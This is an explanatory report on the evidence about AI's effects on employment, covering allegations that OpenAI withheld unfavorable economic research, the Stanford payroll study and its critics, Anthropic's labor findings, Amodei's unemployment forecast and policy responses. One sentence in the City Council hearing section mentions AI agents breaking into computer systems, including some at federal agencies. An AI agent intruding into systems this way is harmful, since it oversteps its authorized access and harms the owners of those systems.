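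Eloundou and her colleagues did not predict when firms would adopt the technology, or whether faster work would mean fewer workers. Some of the press ignored this. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) cites a headline from the trade magazine B&T, "OpenAI reckons ChatGPT can almost definitely make you redundant", and a PCMag headline that ChatGPT could disrupt 19% of US jobs. Euronews was closer to Eloundou's paper when it wrote that 80% of workers could see their jobs "impacted".

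Lund and colleagues found that policy work also omitted the warnings. Researchers used the scores as a starting point for studies of what people do with AI in practice. For example, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), a team at Microsoft, analyzed 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot because earlier work had relied so much on predictions.

OpenAI has done a similar study with about a million ChatGPT conversations. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) reports that each company had a language model sort its conversations, but into different categories. Anthropic used individual O*NET tasks. Microsoft and OpenAI used O*NET's broader "intermediate work activities", and OpenAI then reported its results at a broader level still. An official can learn from Anthropic's data that people use AI to correct errors in software, but OpenAI's published categories are too broad to show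 that.

*GPTs are GPTs* is some evidence that OpenAI used to be willing to publish numbers that alarmed people. It isn't very strong evidence, because a high exposure score also makes OpenAI's product look capable.

### The WIRED report

Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding its AGI Readiness team, which prepared for highly capable AI, and moving the team's economic researchers elsewhere in the company. Ronnie Chatterji became OpenAI's chief economist the same year.

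WIRED reported in December 2025 that, according to four unnamed people familiar with the matter, OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy. The four said this change had contributed to the departure of at least two members of the economic research team, including Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025. The blog beSpacific reproduces the opening of the article in *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

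In a parting message to colleagues, Cunningham described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

*OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, Briefly's digest of the WIRED article, reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, sent a memo shortly afterwards. Kwon wanted the company to "build solutions" as well as publish research on hard subjects. Kwon denied wanting to avoid such subjects and argued that because OpenAI puts AI into the world, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes".

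OpenAI told WIRED that it had only widened the economic research team's scope. The company said the team helps policymakers and the public understand where AI brings benefits and where it may cause disruption.

### How strong the evidence is

Cunningham's departure and Kwon's memo are the best-documented parts of the story, since WIRED names both people and quotes the memo. The central claim, that OpenAI grew reluctant to publish bad news, rests on the four unnamed sources, as does the claim that this reluctance helped drive two people out. Readers cannot tell how many of the four worked on the research or saw a decision being made.

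Cunningham's message is harder to assess, because WIRED's sources relayed it. Retellings have also made it harsher. eWeek describes a team torn between research and advocacy, whereas Briefly's summary says the team abandoned real research to become a "propaganda arm".

No draft, title or result from a withheld study appears to have become public, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI suppressed a sound finding, rejected a weak one or discouraged researchers from starting a study. Any of these might frustrate an economist enough to leave, but only the first would mean the company was keeping a known result from governments.

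Kwon's memo is consistent with the accusation but does not prove it. A company may reasonably want to offer a remedy along with bad news, but remedies take longer to develop than findings. If OpenAI measured a fall in junior hiring in March and waited to report it until it could announce a training program in November, it would add eight months to the reporting lag without suppressing anything.

### What OpenAI has published since

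OpenAI has published a good deal since the WIRED report. It offers downloadable data on how individuals and businesses use its products, and says in *Research and analysis* that the material is partly for policymakers. It has also agreed to share data with the US Labor Department.

In April 2026, OpenAI released *Modeling an AI jobs transition*, a framework for predicting what AI will do to different jobs. The paper argues that knowing which tasks AI can perform is not enough to predict this. Customers may want to deal with a person, an institution may need someone to hold accountable, or lower prices may raise demand so much that employment grows. The argument is reasonable economics and corrects a common misreading of the 2023 scores, but it is also a more comfortable message than that misreading for a company that sells AI.

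*The AI jobs transition framework* gives Cunningham's complaint some support, because it mixes research with advocacy. OpenAI filed the announcement under "Global Affairs", the name of its policy and government relations department. The framework's opening pages promote the company's policy proposals and the idea of "continuing to develop and deploy more advanced models" so that more people can take part in the AI economy. A government economist would have to separate the analysis from the case for the product.

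OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (June 2026) introduces a paper on Codex, the company's programming agent. Agents can work on a task for minutes or hours without supervision. Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own employees, who probably adopt such tools much sooner than most workers.

*Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), published in July, is the study that bears most directly on jobs. It analyzed more than 800,000 work-related messages from US users of ChatGPT Business to measure how often people use AI for tasks that traditionally belong to someone else's occupation. Users had stated their roles when they signed up, which gives the study an advantage over Anthropic's index, where a manager who asks for help with code looks like a programmer.

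According to TechInformed, ChatGPT matched each message to one work activity in O*NET, using up to nine earlier messages as context. If a designer asks it to repair a website script, the message counts as "cross-occupation" because repairing scripts is traditionally engineering work. A request to improve a logo would be "within occupation", and a request to schedule a meeting would be "generic".

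The results were:

| Type of message | Share of all work messages | Share after removing generic messages |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 61.5% | – |
| Within occupation | 21.8% | 56.5% |
| Cross-occupation | 16.8% | 43.5% |

Both percentages for cross-occupation work are correct. Axios' *Workers are crossing job boundaries with AI, OpenAI research shows* (2026) gave the larger one, rounded to 44%. A reader who missed the condition on that figure could conclude that nearly half of people's ChatGPT messages involve tasks from other occupations, when the share is about one in six.

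The pattern varies a lot between occupations. Excluding generic messages, cross-occupation work makes up 77% of messages from customer experience staff and 75% of those from designers. But design tasks account for only 1.7% of messages from people in other fields, compared with 7.4% for engineering and 8.9% for marketing.

Some of these figures depend on definitions. Chin and Richmond give a range of 11% to 30% for cross-occupation messages across the eight groups, but elsewhere put the share for designers at 35.2%. The figures probably differ because many activities belong to several occupations. One count may include all of these activities in a designer's job, while the other assigns each activity only to the occupation it resembles most.

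The study does not show what happened to the people who used to do the borrowed tasks. The designer who fixes the website may have saved the firm a freelance developer's fee, or may have fixed something that nobody would have paid for. Chin and Richmond say they are not estimating which occupations will gain or lose jobs. They find that cross-occupation work makes up 18.9% of typical users' messages in the smallest workspaces and 16.3% in the largest. They suggest this is because small firms have fewer specialists to ask, although heavy users show no steady pattern by workspace size.

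The most useful part for governments may be a warning about statistics. Official descriptions of occupations record how firms divided work in the past. If designers routinely write code, those descriptions will become less accurate, and so will any measure of exposure to AI built on them. A statistics agency could respond by asking workers more often what they do, without first deciding whether AI is destroying jobs.

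Researchers have since used ChatGPT records in other ways. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) examines what employees do with ChatGPT Enterprise six months after their firm adopts it, by industry and seniority. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) compares 36,896 ChatGPT conversations with job postings on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. The conversations run to June 2026, and the paper appeared about five months later, in November. It tracks each type of job only as a share of all postings, so it cannot show whether freelancers have less work overall.

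### Counting the unfavorable results

For a rough count of how often OpenAI reports bad news, a strict test would call a result unfavorable if it measured a loss of jobs, hiring, pay or quality of work for an identifiable group of people. The obvious studies to judge are the jobs framework, the paper on agents and *Work at the Frontier*. Judged by the conclusions that OpenAI puts first when it presents them, none of the three is unfavorable.

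Under a looser test that also counts any leading result a union could reasonably cite as a warning, the score is one out of three. If marketing staff now do work that their firm used to give to engineers, some engineers have reason to worry, though OpenAI presents this finding as workers expanding what they can do. Counting only leading conclusions can also miss a warning further inside a paper, so the score is better evidence of what OpenAI emphasizes than of everything it has disclosed.

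A score of zero does not establish suppression either. Usage data do not record layoffs or pay cuts, so even a candid company that studied only usage would score zero on the strict test. But a company can choose other methods. Anthropic interviewed businesses that use Claude and reported reduced hiring, a finding that would have counted as unfavorable. OpenAI could run similar interviews, or link its records to payroll data with the employers' consent.

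In *The "How" and "Why"*, OpenAI's economists list "changes in work, layoffs, and growth" among their subjects. The examples they give under that heading are *Work at the Frontier* and research on entrepreneurship, neither of which is mainly about layoffs. The company does publish uncomfortable figures on other subjects, including users in emotional distress.

### What outside researchers may publish

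Independent economists could settle part of the dispute if they could see the data and freely report what they found. *OpenAI Economic Research Exchange* (OpenAI, 2026) invited them to apply in June. Each project receives $25,000, another $7,500 a month for a research assistant, and access to approved usage data under a nondisclosure agreement. The suggested questions include which occupations are losing work, how AI changes hiring and who is not benefiting, so the program does not steer applicants away from bad news. OpenAI lists 14 individuals and teams in the first group, from universities including Chicago, Berkeley and Yale.

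Researchers design and analyze their studies independently but have less freedom to publish them. They must share intermediate findings with OpenAI's economists and coordinate publication through a company review, which covers accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context".

Anthropic's pilot with outside groups also allowed the company to review results for accuracy and privacy. "Appropriate context" is much more open to interpretation than accuracy or privacy. If an economist found that firms hired fewer junior staff after adopting ChatGPT, OpenAI might ask for a paragraph explaining that interest rates had also risen, which could be good advice. It might also ask for so many qualifications that no official would notice the result.

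The invitation does not set a deadline for the review or say who settles disagreements between the researcher and the company. It requires at least one written product, which can be a memo, so a project could apparently meet its obligations without publishing anything. OpenAI calls these terms preliminary, and the signed contracts may be clearer.

The program is also too new to judge by its results. OpenAI planned to choose the projects by July 31, 2026, and the short ones are supposed to take two to six months. Even if the short projects started at once, some would run until the end of January 2027, and the longer ones could last until the following summer. An unfavorable paper from the first group would be good evidence against the accusation in WIRED, but a lack of such papers would be harder to interpret, because AI may not have harmed the workers these economists chose to study.

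### How sound studies can mislead a government

Selective publication can mislead even when every published study is correct. Take an invented example. A company studies ten occupations, each with 100,000 workers, and measures without error how AI has changed employment in each one after a year. It publishes the results unless they show a loss:

| Occupations (invented) | Change in employment | Published |
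|---|---|---|
| Four | +2% | Yes |
| Two | No change | Yes |
| Four | –6% | No |

Across all ten occupations, AI has created 8,000 jobs and eliminated 24,000, for a net loss of 16,000, or 1.6%. The six published studies show an average gain of about 1.3%. An official who applied that average to all one million workers would expect about 13,000 extra jobs and might cancel a retraining program. The official could not catch this error by checking the published studies, because they contain no mistakes.

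The official would need to know how many studies the company had finished. An official who knew there were ten could ask about the missing four, or at least avoid treating the other six as typical.

If a government knows that a study exists, the company's failure to publish it can be informative. In another invented example, companies complete 100 studies, half of which find harm. They publish 90% of the reassuring studies but only 30% of those that found harm. That leaves five reassuring studies and 35 that found harm unpublished, so an official who knows that a particular study was finished but not published should think it about 88% likely that it found harm. This inference would be unfair to a company that held back a study only because the work was poor, so honest companies have a reason to explain their decisions.

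Neither calculation covers studies that nobody starts. If a company's economists learn that research on layoffs leads to arguments with management, they may choose other subjects, leaving no unpublished report to leak. Governments can notice this only by comparing the questions a company studies with the questions they need answered.

Medicine has had a similar problem with drug trials. Leading medical journals responded by refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling patients. AI companies could likewise register each economic study's question and expected completion date before seeing the results. This would not force them to study layoffs, but it would reveal any studies they started and never published. Registration would be less demanding than a legal duty to report, and OpenAI already supports a disclosure bill in Congress.

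### The New York City Council hearing

New York City's lawmakers had a chance to ask OpenAI about its research in person at a City Council hearing on October 5, 2026. The council had announced on September 28 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would testify publicly under oath. Its record lists the session as an oversight hearing on the risks of AI. The hearing lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*.

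Much of the attention went to other dangers. Chen (2026) explains in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* that AI agents had recently broken into several computer systems, including some at federal agencies. Izaguirre (2026) reports in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* that former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described a reckless culture at the companies. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that union leaders and advocates for workers also took part.

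OpenAI sent Morgan Dwyer, its head of policy development and operations. Dwyer promised that the company would publish its findings but gave the council no figure for AI's effect on jobs. None of the four company representatives had a job title in economics, so they may not have been able to answer the council's question in detail.

In May, New York City's comptroller had published *AI and New York City's Fiscal Future* (2026), a set of scenarios for planning the city's finances. *Artificial intelligence could potentially eliminate thousands of jobs in New York City* (Zahn, 2026) reports that the comptroller thought thousands of workers could lose their jobs as soon as that year, but acknowledged that the eventual effect was uncertain. Evidence from OpenAI might have helped the city decide which scenario to budget for.

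OpenAI may not have had a figure to give, and an estimate that Dwyer improvised under oath could have done more harm than good. But it would matter a great deal to a city budget office whether OpenAI had not measured this or had measured it and planned to publish later. The council could find out which is true by asking OpenAI for a list of the employment studies it has started, with a publication date for each.

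The council could also hear from employees. Speaker Julie Menin invited the companies' current and former staff to come forward, confidentially if they preferred. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, the US Chamber of Commerce's testimony on ten bills before the council, Tomkowitz (2026) objects to a package that includes whistleblower bounties, civil penalties and private lawsuits. A bounty could help reveal a withheld study, since only insiders would know it existed. But it would help only if the law covered unpublished research on jobs, and an economist bound by a nondisclosure agreement would want to be sure of that before speaking.

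## Entry-level jobs and the response in Washington

OpenAI gave the New York City Council no figure for AI's effect on jobs in October 2026, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly given a national forecast 16 months earlier. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (May 28, 2025) reported his warning that within one to five years AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and raise unemployment to 10–20%. Two senators later cited the forecast when they introduced a bill. So far, the evidence points only to slower hiring of young people in some occupations, and AI is one of several plausible causes.

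### What Amodei forecast

The wording is Axios' summary of an interview. The nearest direct quotation describes one possible future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year "and 20% of people don't have jobs". The forecast covers May 2026 to May 2030, so nobody can show that it is wrong yet. That will still be hard in 2030, because "could" has no probability attached. Legislators need a probability to compare the cost of a program with the loss it might prevent.

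Axios cites no study for either number. Amodei reasoned that models were improving quickly and that companies would switch from using AI to help employees to using it to replace them, in "as little as a couple of years or less". Anthropic's own usage data did not yet show that switch. Its most recent index report at the time classed 57% of Claude.ai conversations as augmentation, and Axios acknowledged that people mainly used AI to help with their jobs.

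The two numbers are also hard to reconcile. With a labor force of about 170 million, a rise in unemployment from 4% to 10% means about 10 million more people out of work, and a rise to 20% means about 27 million more. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a count of roughly 32 million white-collar jobs in the United States. If a third of them were entry-level, losing half of those would put just over five million people out of work and raise unemployment to about 7%. A broader definition of white-collar work could push the estimate past 10%, but reaching 20% would require heavy losses among experienced or manual workers as well.

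Amodei said he was speaking out so that the government and other AI companies would prepare. He also suggested a "token tax", which would send perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model to the government for redistribution, and pointed out that this was against his own economic interest. But he gave the interview after a day on stage promoting his company's latest models, and a claim that AI can replace half of a firm's junior staff also advertises those models.

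### The Stanford payroll study

Three months after the interview, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen released *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the most influential study of AI and young workers so far. It uses data from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million people in the United States. The latest revision, from August 2026, follows a fixed set of firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The sample includes between 3.5 and 5 million of these firms' full-time employees at any time.

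The economists match each job title to an occupation, rank the occupations by their 2023 exposure scores and divide them into fifths. They then compare each month's employment with that of November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed group had kept pace, its employment would be at 110% of its starting level. The actual level is about 19% lower than that (89/110 ≈ 0.81), which is the study's headline figure.

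About half of that 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Jobs in the more exposed occupations fell by 11%.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed occupations grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment rose by 6% in the whole sample and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues therefore find no sign of economy-wide displacement.

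The study's headline figure went from 13% to 16% to 19% in a year, but the last figure was calculated differently. The first two came from a statistical model that adjusted for whatever else was happening at each firm, while the 19% is the simple comparison above. By that comparison, the shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, a slower rise than the headline figures imply.

The gap widened because of hiring, which matches what businesses told Anthropic in interviews. Dismissals don't explain it, since departures of young workers fell in both groups of occupations, and by at least as much in the most exposed ones. Base pay has hardly diverged between the groups, although the data leave out bonuses and shares.

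The study's best evidence that AI is involved uses Anthropic's Economic Index. Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored occupations on how much people use Claude to automate tasks and how much they use it to assist with them. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about ten percentage points lower in occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on automation. The gap shrank to under four points for ages 26 to 30 and was close to zero for the oldest workers. Growth was not similarly lower in occupations that scored higher on assistance. A general slump in office work would not obviously produce this pattern, although one company's users may be a poor guide to how a whole occupation uses AI.

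### How well the result holds up

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in some other respect. The table gives the difference in employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms with records going back to 2018.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Difference in growth |
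|---|---|
| Nothing | –17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | –17.8 points |
| Whether people can do the job from home | –17.3 points |
| Share of job postings offering remote work | –15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | –9.1 points |
| Interest rates, remote postings and degrees together | –8.0 points, not statistically distinguishable from zero |

The gap also appears in data that exclude computer occupations or technology firms, so the end of a hiring boom in Silicon Valley does not fully explain it.

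Education is the only adjustment that halves the estimate. The result is hard to interpret because most exposed occupations employ graduates. The larger figure is better if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks, because adjusting for degrees then removes part of AI's real effect. But graduates may have struggled for a separate reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, in which case the smaller figure is better. It is impossible to tell from the data which explanation is right, so a cautious official should use a range of roughly 9 to 18 points.

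Even that range may not apply to the whole country. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than typical American firms, and more of their employees work in exposed occupations. From 2022 to 2024, the payroll data show a difference of 13 points between the most and least exposed young workers. The Census Bureau's large yearly American Community Survey shows a difference of two points, which could easily be chance. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They disagree mainly in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people in exposed occupations doing much better than others. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of this.

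ADP helps fund the Stanford lab and has the right to review the paper, but only to prevent disclosure of confidential information. OpenAI reserves broader rights over the outside economists it supports.

### Interest rates, aging and timing

The most thorough criticism came from Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, two economists at Google. Google has an interest in the outcome because it sells AI, but anyone can check the economists' argument for themselves. In *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), they blame the Federal Reserve, which in March 2022 began its sharpest series of rate increases in four decades. Job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April of that year, more than six months before ChatGPT was released.

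They also doubt that firms could have reacted so fast. Almost half of the fall in the number of young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had opened ChatGPT's underlying technology to outside developers only that March, and it did not offer a business version until the end of August. In late 2023, fewer than 10% of large firms told the Census Bureau that they planned to use AI within six months.

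Their third argument is that a hiring freeze that treats all ages alike still shrinks the youngest group, which a researcher could mistake for a change aimed at beginners. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers stop hiring for a year without dismissing anyone. A year later, there are no 22-year-olds and the 25-year-olds have turned 26, so the number of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by 25%, from 400 to 300. Older groups keep their size because younger colleagues age into them. Consistent with their argument, Iscenko and Curto Millet found that postings for junior and senior roles had fallen roughly in parallel.

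Brynjolfsson and his colleagues responded to the interest-rate explanation in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026). Using estimates of how strongly each occupation responds to rate changes, they found that the occupations most exposed to AI were on average less sensitive to rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but barely exposed to AI. The estimates are limited because they do not distinguish young workers from old and mostly reflect goods-producing industries. But the gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked, which is hard to explain by rates alone.

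After adjusting for each firm's overall hiring, the team found that the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and accepted that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier fall. The later date makes their case more plausible, because by 2024 firms could buy AI products designed for business. But the adjusted results that support this date changed more than the simple comparisons did when the team improved its data processing for the August revision. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the team's summary, acknowledges that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused.

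The Stanford team's findings only partly answer the aging argument. The team reports that the rate at which workers age out of the group did not change enough to explain the gap, and that firms cut hiring of exposed young workers by more than they would need to keep the number of those workers steady. It found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree, where people start younger. But the team measures actual hires at ADP's clients, while the Google economists measure job advertisements across the country, and employers can advertise jobs they have little intention of filling.

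In the Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired*, government economist Tucker (2026) tests the idea on different data, the linked records of employers and employees. These records do not list occupations, so Tucker compares industries within each state. In the most exposed fifth, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Changes in monetary policy might account for up to a quarter of the relative decline. This is valuable support because the records cover far more employers than ADP's sample. But Tucker finds that hiring dropped immediately, which the Google economists consider implausible and which fits poorly with a decline that starts in 2024. Tucker also finds signs that some of the trends shifted around the start of the pandemic.

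The Stanford data also show an early shift. Young workers in exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020, gaining about 13 points on the others, and have since lost about 30. By about November 2022, they had lost the first 13 and were back where they had been before the pandemic. AI might help to explain the 17 points lost since then.

Remote work is the other serious alternative explanation, since a beginner at home has fewer colleagues to learn from. The Stanford team reports that a study by Lambert and Schindler, based on online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and employment. The team tried the same method on payroll records and still found a separate role for AI exposure. The New York Fed, as quoted by IntuitionLabs, attributes 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates to remote work.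 Higher Ed Dive reports that the economists Rodgers and Kassens estimate that growing demand for AI skills explains about a third of the rise in unemployment among people aged 18 to 24. These shares can't be added together because the studies cover different groups and use different methods.

AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some office occupations, most likely from 2024 onward. The size of the effect is unclear, and the earliest part of the decline in hiring looks more like a result of interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom.

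### What Anthropic's economists found

Anthropic published its own test on March 5, 2026, nine months after Amodei's interview. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) ranked workers by observed exposure and used the household survey to compare unemployment in the top quarter with unemployment among the 30% whose tasks hardly appear in Claude's usage data.

The difference in unemployment between the two groups had barely changed since ChatGPT's release, and the small increase could have been due to chance. The economists said their method could detect a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the exposed group would double from 3% to 6%, but they found no such increase in the data.

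They also considered a far more extreme case, in which everyone in the most exposed tenth of the workforce lost their job and national unemployment rose from 4% to 13%. Unemployment would reach 10%, the bottom of Amodei's range, with about two-thirds as many job losses.

The result for young people was less reassuring. Unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations was flat, but that figure leaves out people looking for a first job. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore counted how many people aged 22 to 25 started a new job each month. The rate held steady at about 2% in the least exposed occupations but fell by about half a percentage point in the most exposed. Since ChatGPT's release, the rate of entry into exposed occupations has averaged 14% less than in 2022, with no such fall among workers over 25.

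The 14% figure only just passes the usual test of statistical significance. Some of the young people may have stayed in their old jobs, taken different ones or gone back to school, and surveys often record job changes wrongly. The figure is useful mainly because it comes from a government survey and points the same way as the payroll records. But the two results are not fully independent, since both rely on the 2023 exposure scores.

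The press reported this mixed result in opposite ways. In its headline for Angelo (2026), *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace*, Fortune called a white-collar Great Recession "absolutely possible", turning an illustration of the method into something like a warning. The Decoder, in *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*, led with the difference between what AI could do and what people use it for. An official who saw only one of these headlines would have misunderstood the study.

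Peter McCrory, who heads Anthropic's economics team, went further in July. He wrote that newer data still showed no relative rise in unemployment among the workers whose tasks Claude automates most, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*. He did not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year later, "at least not because of AI", but agreed that hiring of young workers in roles exposed to AI had softened.

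### The job market at the end of 2026

Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, though forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, and unemployment still fell to 4.0%, according to AP's *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Both can happen if firms stop hiring but keep the staff they have. That would leave people with jobs fairly safe but make it hard to get a first job.

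New graduates have had a harder time than the national unemployment rate suggests. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, puts theirs at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years.

Irwin and Brown describe a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and the nonprofit RAISE US. The report estimates that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. In industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while in other industries it hardly changed.

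The 1.5 million figure measures the gap from a trend line, and the researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring may explain part of it. The entry-level share of postings is stronger evidence, because a general slowdown would have reduced that share in other industries too.

Some economists on the left think AI gets too much of the blame. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* attributes graduates' difficulties largely to low hiring across the economy, and finds no large AI-related job losses in high-tech industries. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn't Happened* (2026) points out that seasonal hiring of teenagers had also slowed, in sectors AI has barely touched. A broad slowdown surely accounts for some of young people's trouble, but it does not explain why young people in occupations exposed to AI have fallen behind others their age.

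Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) in June, "Whatever it is, it's not going away." His lab and ADP now update the main results every month on a public dashboard. The August revision of the study came out six weeks after its data ended, about as fast as Anthropic's index. Tucker's paper was available by May 2026 but covers employment only to the middle of 2025. When the first version of the Stanford study appeared in August 2025, however, the decline was already more than a year old, even by the cautious dating. Payroll firms already had the records, but researchers needed time to get access to them and ask the right question.

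### Sacks, Hawley and Warner

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, made Washington's best-known attack on Anthropic. He wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means shaping the rules to suit one's own business. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a "frenzy" of state laws that he said was hurting startups.

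Lee (2025), in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, explains that Sacks was answering Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had shared an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. The attack was not about jobs, but the same charge could easily be made against the jobs forecast. An official who accepted that charge would have a reason to ignore anything Anthropic published about employment.

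Amodei had publicly rejected the charge by October 21 (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). The technology journalist Reed Albergotti thought Clark and Amodei were sincere, but this was an informed opinion based on years of listening to companies promote themselves and does not prove their sincerity (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). By August 2026, Sacks had left his White House post but was still making the same accusation (Fortune, 2026).

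Whether the forecast is right doesn't depend on whether it is sincere or self-interested. Anthropic has published both an alarming forecast, which might help it obtain rules it likes, and a finding that AI has done little harm, which might help it sell Claude, so anyone determined to find a commercial motive can find one for either.

Three weeks after Sacks's post, on November 5, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would make large employers and federal agencies report AI's effects on their workforces. The bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the same day. Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* reports that the senators cited Amodei's forecast, along with others, as the impetus. They introduced the bill a little over five months after his interview.

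The forecast changed slightly when Hawley repeated it. In the announcement from Senator Mark Warner's office (2025), he gave the period as the next five years and attributed the 10–20% range to "experts", which made one executive's warning about a possibility sound like an expert consensus. Hawley also said that AI was already replacing American workers, a stronger claim than the Stanford economists made about their own data.

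By March 2026, some senators were asking for evidence first. A bipartisan group of nine wrote to the Labor Department, BLS and the Census Bureau, asking them to add questions about AI to surveys such as the monthly household survey. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Push for Better Data as AI's Workforce Impact Comes into Focus* (2026) reports that the senators called the existing evidence conflicting. Later that month, according to Fortune (2026), Warner gave AI executives reasons to temper their public comments about jobs. He had helped turn one of those comments into a bill four months earlier.

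### What the warning achieved, and what it cost

When Hawley and Warner introduced their bill, the Economic Index had been public for nine months and the Stanford study for more than two. Either could have justified asking employers for better data, but the senators led with a forecast that was not based on any published study.

The index's early results were too mild to prompt many politicians to introduce a bill. Amodei, the head of a company that makes the technology, offered a large number and a deadline, and bad news about a product is usually more believable from the seller. His forecast also gave politicians a view of what might happen, while the usage data showed only what people had done with Claude so far.

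The senators' request for more data was also a reasonable response to a claim with little evidence behind it, because collecting data is cheap.

Amodei has changed his public position several times, as Lichtenberg recounts. In January 2026, he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". By May, he was suggesting that if AI did 90% of a job, people would expand the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. In June, he said that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. In July, Anthropic's head of economics said that AI had not had a significant effect on the US labor market.

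These statements can all be consistent, because McCrory was describing the present and Amodei was mostly describing the future. But a senator's aide could quote Anthropic in support of almost any policy on jobs. If the index shows a real deterioration, officials who remember an earlier alarm may wait for someone else to confirm it, which would lengthen the response lag.

Amodei could have reduced this risk by giving a probability and saying what he expected to see first. For example, he might have predicted a 30% chance of 10% unemployment by 2030, with hiring of junior staff falling a year or two before layoffs rose. Officials could then have checked the hiring prediction against the Stanford data within months. However, this forecast would have drawn less press attention, and senators might not have quoted it.

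### Help for young workers

No federal measure aimed at young workers in exposed occupations appears to have taken effect by early December 2026, 18 months after the interview and 15 months after the Stanford study. PYMNTS reported in March that Congress had not enacted any significant law on AI and work, although members had proposed training programs and reporting requirements. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, reports that Anthropic committed $350 million of its own money in June, including $200 million for research.

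Disagreement about why entry-level hiring has fallen makes it harder to choose a response. Iscenko and Curto Millet warn that blaming AI alone could lead to remedies that are too narrow. If high interest rates stopped firms from hiring, retraining young programmers as nurses would be a mistake, because programming jobs would return when borrowing became cheaper. If AI now does work that beginners used to do, those jobs may not return, and young people will need another way to gain experience.

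Some measures would make sense whatever is causing the shortage of entry-level jobs. A subsidy for employers who give people their first job would help a graduate shut out by AI, by interest rates or by remote work. Its main drawback is that the government would also pay for many people whom firms would have hired anyway. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, has proposed using revenue from AI-driven productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. Such jobs would give young people work, but a graduate trained in accounting might not want to become a carer.

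## The US Labor Department's AI Workforce Hub

The AI Workforce Hub is a US Labor Department project to combine company data with official statistics to find out how AI is affecting jobs. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and dozens of other organizations have promised to share data, but no law requires them to. No other US arrangement connects AI companies' records so directly with the officials responsible for employment policy.

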